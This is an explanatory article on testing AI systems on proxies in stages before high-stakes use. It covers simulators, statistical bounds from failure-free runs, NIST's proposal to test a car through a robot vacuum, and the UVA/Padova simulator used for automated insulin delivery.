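# Testing AI systems on proxies, stage by stage, before high-stakes use

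## What proxy testing is and why it comes in stages

Proxy testing means trying a system on a stand-in for the real situation before anyone depends on it. Car makers crash cars with dummies in the seats, and pilots rehearse engine fires in a flight simulator. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) do much the same with software that drives, sets drug doses, advises patients or operates a computer for someone.

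The *target* is the real system in its real use, which somebody has to make a decision about. A *proxy* is whatever testers examine or measure in place of part of the target. Most developers use several proxies in a row and call each step a *stage*, with each stage closer to real use than the last. A *gate* is the rule used between stages to decide whether the system moves on, stops or needs more testing.

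The most obvious reason to test on proxies first is that a test in real use could injure someone. It would be irresponsible, for example, to connect an insulin controller to a patient to find out whether it overdoses. Some situations are also too rare to wait for. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van just as the brakes respond late may not turn up in years of ordinary driving, but a simulator can produce the scene on demand. Physical tests are also expensive, because robots break and operators must be paid. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of how to justify trust in robots, recommends virtual tests for combinations of people, lighting, communication delays, worn hardware and malicious inputs that would be expensive or unsafe to stage physically. For research with human participants, Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, propose large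 panels of people who use commercial AI systems on substitute tasks, so that researchers can study high-stakes risks without exposing anyone to harm.

### What a proxy can replace

A proxy can stand in for the system itself. Testers might develop a method on a robot vacuum cleaner before applying it to a car, because a vacuum cleaner that makes a mistake will at worst bump into a chair.

A proxy can also replace the people the system deals with, as when an actor describes chest pains to a medical chatbot. Software can play the part more cheaply, but Schwartz and Waters object that scripted agents lack the variability of real people and so can miss effects that build up over time, such as a user's growing reliance on the system.

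The most familiar kind of proxy replaces a system's surroundings. For example, a driverless car's planning software can run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that generates the streets, traffic, weather and sensor readings.

Testers can leave the surroundings fairly realistic and replace only the consequences of the system's outputs. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by operating software tools, might work in a copy of an online shop where an order for 400 chairs results in no delivery. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) warn in *AI Sandboxes* that a high score in such an environment is evidence that the agent completes tasks with the tools it has been given, but no evidence that anyone could contain the damage once the agent holds a real account.

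Finally, a proxy test may measure a different outcome from the one that matters. A hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic tool makes patients healthier might measure how often the tool agrees with a specialist, which is a surrogate outcome. The two outcomes can differ for mundane reasons. Schwartz and Waters point out that a "correct" output may still need so much human checking that it adds work instead of saving it.

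Most tests make several of these substitutions at once. A simulated drive in CARLA, for example, replaces the surroundings, the other road users and the consequences of a crash. Listing them separately is useful because a convincing substitute in one place doesn't make up for a poor one elsewhere. A test with a superb actor may still use a worthless outcome measure.

### A generic sequence of stages

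Singh and colleagues describe a sequence of test stages for AI that controls physical devices. Each stage drops an assumption that the previous one needed and adds a new risk for the testers to manage.

| Stage | Assumption it drops | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Offline test on recorded data | None yet | A good score, with the effects of the system's own actions untested |
| Closed-loop simulation | The system's actions do not affect what it meets next | Errors in the simulated world |
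| Real software in a simulated setting | The test version runs like the deployed version | Leaks into live networks |
| Real hardware in a simulated setting | Devices respond as modelled, and on time | Physical damage |
| Supervised pilot | The modelled setting contains everything that matters | Direct harm to people, loss of privacy |
| Monitored use | Conditions stay as they were | Lasting exposure of data, harm if repairs come late |

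In an offline test of a robot arm meant to lift boxes in a warehouse, the software picks a grip point in each recorded image, and testers count the errors. Its choice doesn't affect the next image. In a closed-loop simulation, a clumsy grip shifts the box and the software has to deal with the new position, so small errors can compound. However, testers now depend on the simulator's model of boxes and grippers. Singh and colleagues imagine a robot policy that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot, because the simulator idealised how the gripper yields under pressure.

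Engineers call the next two steps software in the loop and hardware in the loop. In the first, they connect the production software to the simulated warehouse, which exposes faults in how the parts fit together. Production software may also contain real passwords and reach real services, so the testers need a sealed network. In the second, they attach the real controller and motors, so a delayed message that could previously only corrupt a simulated position can now move a steel arm. Emergency stops therefore have to work independently of the software under test, because a stop command sent through that software could get stuck in a blocked queue.

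In a supervised pilot, the arm works among real boxes and workers, with limits on what it may do and a person ready to intervene. This is the first stage at which testers can encounter something nobody thought to model. The pilot is still a proxy in one respect, because the supervisor catches errors that later users may not. Only monitored use removes that difference. It also shows how the arm performs as conditions change over time, when suppliers change the packaging, grippers wear, and staff find shortcuts.

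Real use does not produce clean evidence by itself either. A lack of recorded harm may reflect limited exposure, cautious use or luck, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes its examples from automated driving, lists other ways such data can mislead. For example, the recorded event may not represent the ability in question, or nobody may have defined how many opportunities for failure there were.

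The stages in the table also don't have to run in strict order. When the arm drops a box in the pilot, engineers should add that case to the simulator and rerun it after every software change. Late stages don't make early ones redundant, because engineers cannot use a field trial to reconstruct a software timing fault that nobody logged. They also need physical tests to establish how fast a relay opens, since even a repeatable simulation cannot establish that.

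The sequence for a language model without a body is similar but looser. Developers might test the model on a fixed set of questions, then in simulated conversations, then with real tools on a closed network, and then in a limited release.

### When a result carries over

Every proxy test relies on the inference that the system will behave on the target as it did on the proxy. This inference holds only if the proxy and the target share the features that produce the behaviour; their other features can differ. A virtual town with cartoon graphics may work well for testing whether the planning software gives way at junctions. But even a photorealistic town is useless for testing late braking if its clock advances in fixed steps, because that hides every missed deadline.

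*Fidelity* is how closely a proxy reproduces the features of the target that matter to the claim being tested, so the same simulator can have high fidelity for one claim and low fidelity for another. Singh and colleagues therefore insist on validating separately each channel that a claim depends on. A realistic image of a gripping hand, for example, is not evidence that the simulated contact force is right. They cite Cosmos, a learned model that generates scenes for training and testing robots, whose images can look plausible even when the physics of contact is wrong. Repeatable results don't establish fidelity either, because a faulty simulator can give the same wrong answer every time.

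*External validity* is the degree to which a result found under test conditions holds outside them. It is a property of the result, unlike fidelity, which describes the proxy. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) repeats a common formulation of external validity as whether a causal relationship holds over variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. Those variations match the substitutions above fairly closely, with the AI system as the treatment.

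Testers can still draw conclusions about the target from a proxy that differs from it, provided they know what the differences are. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2015) argue that researchers must justify transferring a result from one population to another, which isn't always possible. Researchers draw a diagram of what the two populations share and where they differ, then use a formal procedure to determine whether an effect found in one can be inferred for the other, and which measurements that would take.

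Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both worked correctly. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3 to 4, the classifier would get 90.7% right. Either tester could have found that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by the real ratio.

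Reweighting by species works only if we know the real mix and the recognition rates stay the same outside the test. If people mostly photograph their cats at dusk and the test cats sat in daylight, reweighting by species won't correct for the difference in light. For open-ended conversation, we can't even determine the mix of inputs. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) observes that what a user types next may depend on the model's last reply, the interface and the user's task. Writing down a probability distribution over such inputs gives no reason to expect future users' inputs to follow it.

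The most direct way to check a proxy is to run the same cases on it and on the real thing. Singh and colleagues cite SIMPLER, a robotics project that compares control policies on paired real and simulated tasks to see whether the policies rank the same in both. When they do, developers have grounds for using the simulator to choose between similar policies, but they still don't know whether the chosen policy is safe for people to stand near.

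### What a run without failures rules out

Suppose that a system passes every trial. How high could its failure rate still be?

Let *p* be the unknown probability of failure in one trial, and assume that *p* is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%; with any higher failure rate, a clean run would have been less likely still. So the equation to solve is

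(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*. The equation becomes *np* ≈ 3, and the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/300, or 1%. A system that fails once in every 200 uses would still pass such a test about one time in five, because 0.995^300 is about 0.22.

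Medical statisticians have made this point for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed it to surgeons who reported series of operations with no complications, and recommended the rule for more than 30 patients. For smaller groups, Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact bound, 1 − α^(1/*n*), where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. In their example, seven patients without hearing loss are enough to conclude with 90% confidence that a treatment causes it in fewer than 31% of patients. That may justify a larger trial, but it doesn't show that the treatment is harmless.

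To rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000, testers need 30,000 trials without a failure. To rule out a rate above one in a million, they need three million. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

Independence is the assumption that most often fails. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how failures cluster. A sudden change in driving conditions can make a car commit several mistakes in a row, and one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause the next. Repeated simulations may not be independent either. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the system fails, they have 30 independent trials, not 300, and the bound on the failure rate is about 10%. Salako and Zhao also find that an assessor who starts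 with too little confidence in a system can end up with even less after a long run without failures. This is roughly because such a run also fits a system whose failures are rare but come in long bursts.

Even with perfect independence, *p* is the failure rate under test conditions. It equals the failure rate in real use only if testers sample each kind of case as often as it occurs in real operation, a distribution reliability engineers call the operational profile, and if each case has the same result on the proxy as it would on the target. Suppose driving software never fails by day but fails on one night trip in 20. Its developers simulate 300 daytime trips, see no failures and compute an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. If two in five real trips are at night, the software fails on 2% of real trips. Simulating another 2,700 daytime trips would lower the bound to 0.1%, but the software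 would still fail on 2% of real trips.

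## NIST's proposal to test a dangerous system through a harmless one

In September 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical guidance, published a short white paper titled *Proxy Validation and Verification for Critical AI Systems* (Laplante, DeFranco and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that developers who cannot safely test a dangerous AI system should find or build a harmless one that resembles it, and test that instead. Its main example is the one mentioned earlier, a robot vacuum cleaner tested in place of a car.

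NIST calls the method proxy verification and validation. In engineering, verification means checking that each step of development produced what it was supposed to, and validation means checking that a system meets its requirements.

The white paper builds on two conference papers from 2022. Laplante, Kassab and Defranco (2022), in *Proxy Verification and Validation For Critical Autonomous and AI Systems*, consider machines that engineers cannot fully test before relying on them. A spacecraft can't go through all its operating modes until after launch, and nobody can dangerously overheat a real nuclear power plant to test its response. Laplante and colleagues claim only that a robot vacuum may be a suitable proxy for "some aspects" of an autonomous vehicle. DeFranco, Kassab and Laplante (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Critical AI System Characteristics*, add a scheme for describing systems so that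 developers can match them with proxies.

### The five phases

In phase 1, developers decide whether their system is critical. They start from the 16 sectors that the US government lists as critical infrastructure, such as energy, healthcare and transport. This test is very broad. The list also includes lodging and retail, so a robot vacuum in a hotel might count as critical. The white paper's glossary has a more useful criterion, which is whether a failure could cause substantial harm to the public.

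In phase 2, they look for proxies by comparing systems on five dimensions:

- the physical environment, such as land, air or space
- the purpose of the AI, such as planning or providing a service
- operational characteristics, meaning what the system does and what happens if it fails
- the algorithms
- the development techniques, including the programming language.

The proxy can come from a different field than the target. But if the systems learn from data, confidence in the result depends on their training data being equivalent, which Laplante and colleagues concede may be impossible.

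In Phase 3, developers check whether the proxies match each other and the target by running ordinary use cases on all of them and comparing the results. To compare obstacle avoidance, for example, they might put a shoebox in front of the vacuum and a large crate in front of the car on a closed track, then see whether both steer around the obstacle in the same way.

If the systems are similar enough, developers go on to phase 4 and write misuse cases for each proxy. These describe what could go wrong, including broken sensors, attackers and misidentified obstacles, and developers rank them by risk. In phase 5, they test the misuse cases on the proxies. The white paper covers this last phase in one sentence, with no guidance on how many tests to run, what counts as a pass or how to apply the result to the car.

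Developers compare the car and the proxy in ordinary conditions, where testing the car is safe. The method therefore depends on the assumption that the two would also behave alike in dangerous conditions, where developers can test only the proxy.

### From a robot vacuum to a car

The white paper's example is a test of the obstacle avoidance algorithm in a driverless car's navigation system. The paper ranks four machines from least to most capable and critical: a robot vacuum, a robot weed killer, a robot lawn mower and the car. According to the paper, results should carry over from each machine to the next because all four use similar algorithms for navigation and obstacle avoidance. If so, developers could find a fault in the algorithm by testing the vacuum, where a collision might only scuff a table leg.

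To describe operational characteristics, Laplante and colleagues use five codes, O1 to O5. They score every machine in the ladder except the lawn mower.

| Code | What it records | Car | Weed killer | Vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 | Whether the system moves (1) or not (0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| O2 | Missions, with a 1 for each that applies | 11111 | 11111 | 11111 |
| O3 | Financial consequences, 0 to 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
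| O4 | Social consequences, such as loss of privacy, 0 to 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| O5 | Human risk, 0 to 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The five digits of O2 stand for navigating, finding a target, attacking a target, gathering something and delivering something. The three machines have identical entries on the other four dimensions. They all operate on land, have the same purposes, run software written in Java and use the "KMP algorithm". The white paper doesn't explain this term, which in computer science usually refers to a method for searching text.

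Some of these entries are hard to take literally. A score of 11111 means a robot vacuum attacks targets and makes deliveries, and an O3 of 0 means a car crash costs nothing. The scores also can't explain the order of the ladder, because the vacuum and the weed killer match on every entry. They may be best read as an example of how to fill in the form.

For phase 4, the white paper examines three misuse cases for the weed killer, which follows a learned path to the garden, identifies weeds and sprays them.

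| What fails | What happens | Criticality |
|---|---|---|
| Camera sensor | The robot misses a weed, or sprays poison on an object, a vegetable, a person or an animal | Low to high, depending on what it sprays or damages |
| Machine learning | Someone hacks the algorithm, and the robot avoids weeds or runs into objects | Low to high, depending on what it sprays |
| GPS | The robot sprays a neighbour, or runs into a fence or garden ornament | Low to high, depending on what it breaks or sprays |

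All three cases have the same range of criticality, so the table doesn't yet rank them as phase 4 requires. It also doesn't show what each case would mean for a car, which doesn't spray poison. The part most likely to apply to a car is the beginning of each case, when a sensor fails and the software either detects the failure or keeps running. Developers could test that part on a weed-killing machine filled with water.

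### Why similar scores are not enough

The human-risk scores are the strangest entries in the example. A 9 may be right for a machine that sprays poison, but it is too high for a vacuum. If a vacuum were that dangerous, there would be no reason to test on it instead of the car.

In Phase 2, developers are supposed to match operational characteristics, which include human risk. Correcting the vacuum's risk score from 9 to a realistic 1 would therefore make it a worse match for the car, even though its low risk is the reason for using it. The taxonomy needs to separate the features that should match, such as how the system moves and decides, from the consequences, which should be as different as possible.

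A more serious objection is that machines with the same algorithm can fail in different ways. Suppose a vacuum and a car both react to an obstacle a tenth of a second late. The vacuum, moving at 0.3 metres per second, travels an extra three centimetres, while the car, moving at 50 km/h, travels an extra 1.4 metres. The vacuum could therefore pass every test despite a delay that could kill a pedestrian if it occurred in the car.

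The same component can produce different results in two settings. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, ran the same pedestrian detector in two commercial driving simulators. In each, a search program generated 400 scenarios in which a car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian crossing a plain, straight road. The detector missed the pedestrian in 229 scenarios in the first simulator, but only 78 of those (34%) were safety violations in the second. Of the 236 violations found in the second simulator, 212 (90%) recurred in the first. The detector also failed in the second simulator in 38 of the 171 scenarios where it had worked in the first.

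Many of the differences came from how the simulators modelled movement, which changed how close the car and the pedestrian came. The only condition reliably associated with missed pedestrians in both simulators was a car speed of 72 km/h or more. Robot vacuums don't reach that speed, so testing one could not have revealed this weakness.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, come closer to testing the inference from ordinary conditions to dangerous ones. They compared a real 1:16-scale car with a simulated copy on the same 11-metre track, and trained three neural network designs separately for each car. In ordinary conditions, all of them drove 50 laps without leaving the road. The steering commands did not differ statistically between the two settings, although the cars' paths did. The two cars could easily have passed as similar in a phase 3 comparison.

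The researchers then degraded the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and changes in brightness. In 165 of 285 configurations (58%), the two cars failed equally badly or not at all. The real car did worse in 76 and the simulated one in 44. The real car left the track in 25 of 86 tests that the simulated car completed without a failure. So two systems can match well in ordinary use and still differ when something goes wrong, which is the situation phase 5 is supposed to cover.

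A vacuum resembles a car much less than a scale model does, and even scale models are imperfect proxies. In *Small-Scale Testbeds for Connected and Automated Vehicles and Robot Swarms*, Xu, Betz and colleagues (2025) note that small vehicles often rely on indoor positioning systems that don't work outdoors, and that they respond differently to the same control inputs. Tyre wear, payload and road friction also have different effects on a full-size car. Xu and colleagues add that small vehicles are still useful because real hardware exposes delays and faulty interactions between parts that simulators can miss. But Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, caution that testing on a small physical car does not by itself show that the results apply to a full-size one.

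### The authors' replies

Laplante and colleagues anticipate some of these objections. They accept that a proxy probably won't cover every feature of the target, but argue that it is still valuable because it only has to cover the features that developers cannot test directly.

This is a good defence of using proxies to look for faults. If the vacuum freezes when two obstacles are equally far away, developers can check whether the car's software has the same flaw, and they lose little if it doesn't. A vacuum that never fails is much weaker evidence about the car, because a run without failures puts a limit only on the vacuum's failure rate. Phase 3 also has no direct comparison for the features that nobody can test on the car.

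The white paper describes its taxonomy as a starting point for different industries to refine. It calls the 0-to-9 scales arbitrary and says that 0 to 99 would work as well. However, a finer scale wouldn't show developers how similar a proxy must be to the real system, and the white paper sets no threshold. It also leaves out the weighting system that DeFranco, Kassab and Laplante proposed in 2022 for matching systems with proxies, which would at least show which differences matter most. To choose a threshold, developers would also need evidence from pairs of systems about how often failures carry over at a given level of similarity, but the white paper reports no experiment.

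The white paper's most promising suggestion is to borrow measures of similarity from transfer learning, the practice of taking a model trained on one data set and using it in a different environment. Researchers in that field already measure how much two data sets differ. The paper notes that the problem is harder for proxies because the model may differ as well as the environment.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines a measure that could help with the environment. Its purpose is to compare the data that a model learned from with the data it meets in use, but the same calculation works for a proxy and a target. Testers describe each situation by a few attributes and list the combinations of values that occur in each data set. If *T* is the set of combinations in the target's data and *P* is the set in the proxy's data,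 the measure is

(number of combinations in *T* but not in *P*) / (number of combinations in *T*).

A result of 0 means the proxy has met every combination the target meets, and 1 means it has met none of them.

Suppose testers record whether the light is bright or dark, the ground dry or wet, and the obstacle fixed or moving. There are 12 possible pairs of values, such as dark and wet, and the car encounters all of them. A vacuum that runs only on dry floors misses four, so the measure is 4/12, or 0.33. If the testers also record whether the machine is moving slowly or fast, and the vacuum is always slow, it misses 11 of 24 pairs and the measure rises to 0.46. The measure therefore depends on which attributes the testers think to record. It also doesn't show whether the two machines behave alike in the situations they share.

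Other researchers have measured behaviour directly. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) uses simple programs that imitate AI controllers, so that testers can search the programs for unsafe behaviour. It measures how similar a program and a controller are by the average difference between their outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, the average difference was 0.31, and 1.6 of the violations found in the program were false alarms. Testers can count false alarms here because they can safely try each violation on the real controller, which developers of a driverless car can't do for the most dangerous cases.

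*Two is Better Than One* (2023) also offers some support for using several proxies, as the ladder does. Researchers tested lane-keeping software in two general-purpose simulators and prioritized the failures that appeared in both. Together, the simulators predicted failures in a more faithful simulation of the car better than either did alone. But both simulated the same driving task, so the result doesn't show that tests on a vacuum and a weed killer would improve predictions about a car.

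Laplante and colleagues offer the method as a suggestion and say that it would be a significant research advance if it worked. Nobody appears to have published a trial or detailed criticism of it since. Researchers could run a small trial without endangering anyone by planting known faults in navigation software shared by a robot vacuum and a scale-model car, then counting how many of the failures on one also occur on the other.

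## Simulated patients for automated insulin delivery

The NIST white paper reports no experiment, but since 2008 developers of automated insulin delivery have tested their systems on a proxy, a computer simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, before trying them on people. The trials in people revealed some of the simulation's errors.

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lets tissues absorb glucose from the blood. Patients have to replace the insulin themselves, and the right dose changes with food, exercise and the time of day.

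### How a wrong dose can kill

An automated system has three parts. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a dosing algorithm (the controller) calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin. Each dose affects later readings, so engineers call this closed-loop control. In open-loop treatment, the patient decides the dose.

The loop is slow to respond. Kovatchev (2012), in *Diabetes Technology*, reports that in most studies the sensor lagged behind blood glucose by 4 to 10 minutes, because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells. Insulin also takes time to get from the skin into the blood, and it can't be removed once delivered. If glucose climbs after a meal, a bad controller may keep adding insulin because the earlier doses haven't worked yet, and when they all take effect, glucose drops too far.

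The brain runs mainly on glucose and can store only a few minutes' supply (Visentin, 2016, *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*). Severely low blood glucose can cause unconsciousness and, according to Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, death within six hours. Too little insulin is also harmful, but most of the damage, to blood vessels, eyes and kidneys, builds up over years.

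The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL). Kovatchev describes a risk score that reflects the greater danger of lows. For a glucose reading *G*, the score is

10 × [1.509 × ((ln *G*)^1.084 − 5.381)]².

The score is zero at 112.5 mg/dL. It is about 22.5 at 50 mg/dL and almost the same at 250 mg/dL, although 250 is more than twice as far from 112.5 as 50 is.

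### The 300 virtual patients

Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built the simulator, which Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues (2009) describe in *In Silico Preclinical Trials*. "In silico" means in a computer simulation. Testers plug in a controller, choose a schedule of meals, and let the controller dose a virtual patient through a virtual sensor and pump. Simulating a day takes less than two seconds.

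The core of the simulator is a set of equations for where glucose comes from and where it goes. If *P* is the amount of glucose in the blood plasma and *Q* the amount in slower tissues such as muscle, then

d*P*/d*t* = liver output + meal absorption − brain use − loss in urine − *k*₁*P* + *k*₂*Q*

d*Q*/d*t* = *k*₁*P* − *k*₂*Q* − uptake.

The terms with *k*₁ and *k*₂ describe glucose moving between blood and tissues. Insulin acts in two places, by reducing the liver's output and by increasing uptake. The 2008 version calculated uptake as

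(*V*₀ + *V*₁*X*) × *Q*/(*K* + *Q*),

where *X* is the delayed effect of insulin and the other letters are constants that differ between patients. Further equations follow food through the stomach and gut, and insulin from the skin into the blood.

A virtual patient is one set of values for the model's 26 adjustable parameters. The simulator has 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Given the same meal and the same five units of insulin, they produce different glucose curves. The simulator includes this variation because a controller tuned to an average patient might overdose someone who is unusually sensitive to insulin.

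According to Visentin, researchers had fitted the model to 204 healthy people, so these values did not come directly from people with diabetes. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that the team kept the variation found among non-diabetic adults and changed some averages, for example by raising the liver's glucose output. The team then derived the virtual children and adolescents from the virtual adults by making further changes, including raising insulin sensitivity for children and lowering it for adolescents.

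The team also modelled the equipment. The virtual sensor reproduces the delay, calibration errors and random noise of three commercial devices, and the virtual pump delivers insulin in small steps, as two commercial pumps do. Kovatchev and colleagues deliberately made the virtual sensor's errors larger than those they expected from real sensors in supervised clinic studies.

Before the first trials, the team compared the virtual patients with real data. Among other things, they checked that the simulator could reproduce the range of insulin responses in children and adults, and the glucose curves of adults in whom researchers had induced moderately low blood sugar.

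### What the FDA accepted in 2008

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in the preclinical testing of closed-loop controllers. The simulator did not replace human trials. According to Dalla Man and colleagues, the acceptance covered only a single-meal scenario. Later authors, including Huang and colleagues, call the simulator "approved" by the FDA, which can suggest a broader endorsement than the FDA gave.

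In April 2008, the FDA permitted a human trial of a controller solely on the basis of simulations. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that large simulations can represent differences between patients better than small animal trials can, and that simulations let testers push a controller closer to its limits.

The same developers write that good performance in the simulator "does not guarantee *in vivo* performance", meaning in living patients. They think simulation helps to test extreme situations, check that a controller is stable and rule out designs that don't work.

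As with the robot vacuum, a failure on the proxy is more useful than a run without failures. Even if a controller keeps all 300 virtual patients safe, developers can't apply the rule of three to people, because the same equations simulate all 300 patients and an error in those equations could affect every run.

### From the clinic to the home

Cobelli, Maran and colleagues (2010) summarize the first multinational trial, held in 2008 and 2009, in *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus*. The team designed the controller entirely in simulation, which took less than six months. They then recruited 20 adults: 11 in Virginia, six in Padova and three in Montpellier. Each adult spent two 22-hour sessions in a clinic, three to four weeks apart, with the same kind of sensor and pump. Patients chose their own doses under a doctor's supervision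 in one session, and the controller took over for 14.5 hours in the other.

Night-time episodes below 70 mg/dL fell from 23 to 5 under closed-loop control. The share of the night that patients spent between 70 and 140 mg/dL rose from 64% to 78%. These results are encouraging, but 20 nights are too few to learn much about rare emergencies. Even if no patient had needed emergency treatment, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate of such emergencies would have been about 14% per night.

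Many early trials concentrated on the night for two reasons. The review *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* notes that most episodes of severe low blood sugar happen during sleep, and that meals and exercise don't complicate dosing overnight. Researchers at Cambridge made their overnight trials harder by adding afternoon exercise, alcohol or different evening meals. In children and adolescents, closed-loop control raised the share of time spent in a target range of about 70 to 145 mg/dL from 40% to 60%.

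Some practical problems also did not show up in the clinic. In two randomized trials that Kovatchev discusses, staff typed the sensor readings into the controller and entered its commands into the pump by hand, so the trials did not test the connections between devices. A 2012 trial with 38 patients automated the whole loop, but the system ran on a laptop wired to the sensor and pump, so patients could not use it outside the clinic. The first two-day trials of a wearable, phone-based system outside hospital had begun in Padova and Montpellier in October 2011.

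Researchers then moved their trials to places where patients lived more normally but staff could still watch them. *Coming of age*, a review of the field, lists several randomized trials in such settings.

| Setting | Participants | Duration | Measure | Closed loop | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes camp | 56 children and adolescents | One night | Low-glucose events | 7 | 22 |
| Diabetes camp | 20 children and adolescents | 5 to 6 nights | Time in target range | 62% | 55% |
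| Diabetes camp | 21 adolescents and adults | 6 days and nights | Time in target range | 69.9% | 73.1% |
| Restaurant and hotel | 18 adults | 40 hours | Index of low-glucose risk | 0.64 | 1.12 |

The results are less uniform than those from the clinic. Neither difference in time in range was statistically significant, and in the trial with 21 participants the closed-loop average was slightly lower. The comparison group in that trial used pumps that stop automatically when glucose falls too low, which is a tougher comparison than an ordinary pump. The result suggests that this simple safety feature provides some of the benefit.

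In the home trials, no staff were present either. *Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* (Thabit, Elleri and colleagues, 2015) combined trials with 24 adults and 16 adolescents. *Multinational Home Use of Closed-Loop Control Is Safe and Effective* (2016) covers 30 adults at six centres in four countries, who used the Virginia group's wearable system overnight and then around the clock.

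*Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* reports a 12-week randomized trial of a different system in children, adolescents and adults with poorly controlled glucose. Participants using the system, without supervision or remote monitoring, spent 10.8 percentage points more of their time in the target range than the comparison group, or about 2.6 more hours a day. Brown and colleagues (2019) then ran the pivotal trial of the Virginia group's approach, which was meant to support a decision on authorization. This six-month trial randomly assigned patients to closed-loop control or to a sensor and pump that they managed themselves.

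FDA-approved commercial systems now use both main types of controller, according to Huang and colleagues. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers react to the measured glucose and how it is changing. Model-predictive controllers forecast glucose with a model of the patient and choose a dose accordingly.

Time in range is itself a surrogate outcome. Patients care about avoiding comas, blindness and kidney failure, which are too rare or develop too slowly to measure in a trial of a few months.

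### What the trials corrected

Trials in people soon showed that real patients had low glucose much more often than the simulator's virtual patients did, as Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) report in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*. For a safety test, underestimating low glucose is worse than overestimating it, because an aggressive controller could look safe in simulation and then cause low glucose in people.

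Dalla Man and colleagues attributed the problem partly to how insulin works when glucose is already low. In the 2008 version, a given insulin effect *X* counted the same at any glucose level. Experiments in patients had shown that insulin actually acts more strongly below a certain threshold, so a fall in glucose can accelerate. The 2013 version therefore calculates uptake as

[*V*₀ + *V*₁*X*(1 + *r* × risk)] × *Q*/(*K* + *Q*).

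Here *r* is a constant. The risk term is zero when glucose is at or above the patient's normal fasting level, grows as glucose falls below that level, and stops growing at 60 mg/dL.

The team also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose by making the liver release more of it. They lowered the virtual patients' average fasting glucose from 140 to 120 mg/dL, which matched the target in recent trials and started the patients closer to dangerously low glucose.

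The researchers checked the new version by comparing 100 virtual adults with 24 real patients, who had each eaten dinner and breakfast on two occasions, giving 96 glucose curves. The revised simulator reproduced the frequency of low glucose well. This is much better evidence than there was for the simulator in 2008, but it comes from the simulator's own developers and covers only adults after two kinds of meal, so it doesn't directly support the virtual children.

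The developers knew about another weakness from the start. A person's sensitivity to insulin can change during the day, but Kovatchev and colleagues left this out of the simulator because nobody had measured it well enough. A dose that suits a virtual patient at breakfast therefore also suits the same patient at dinner, which makes a long simulation too easy for the controller. Dalla Man and colleagues warned that this would make simulations of several meals unrealistic.

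Visentin found that the model could describe 47 patients over 23-hour sessions with three meals once insulin sensitivity and food absorption were allowed to vary from meal to meal. A separate experiment on 20 patients suggested seven daily patterns of insulin sensitivity, and Visentin assigned each virtual patient to one of them. Sensitivity in that experiment was lower at breakfast on average, but the difference was not statistically significant in such a small and varied group. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018), in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*, also added the early-morning rise in glucose that many patients have and new models of sensor error.

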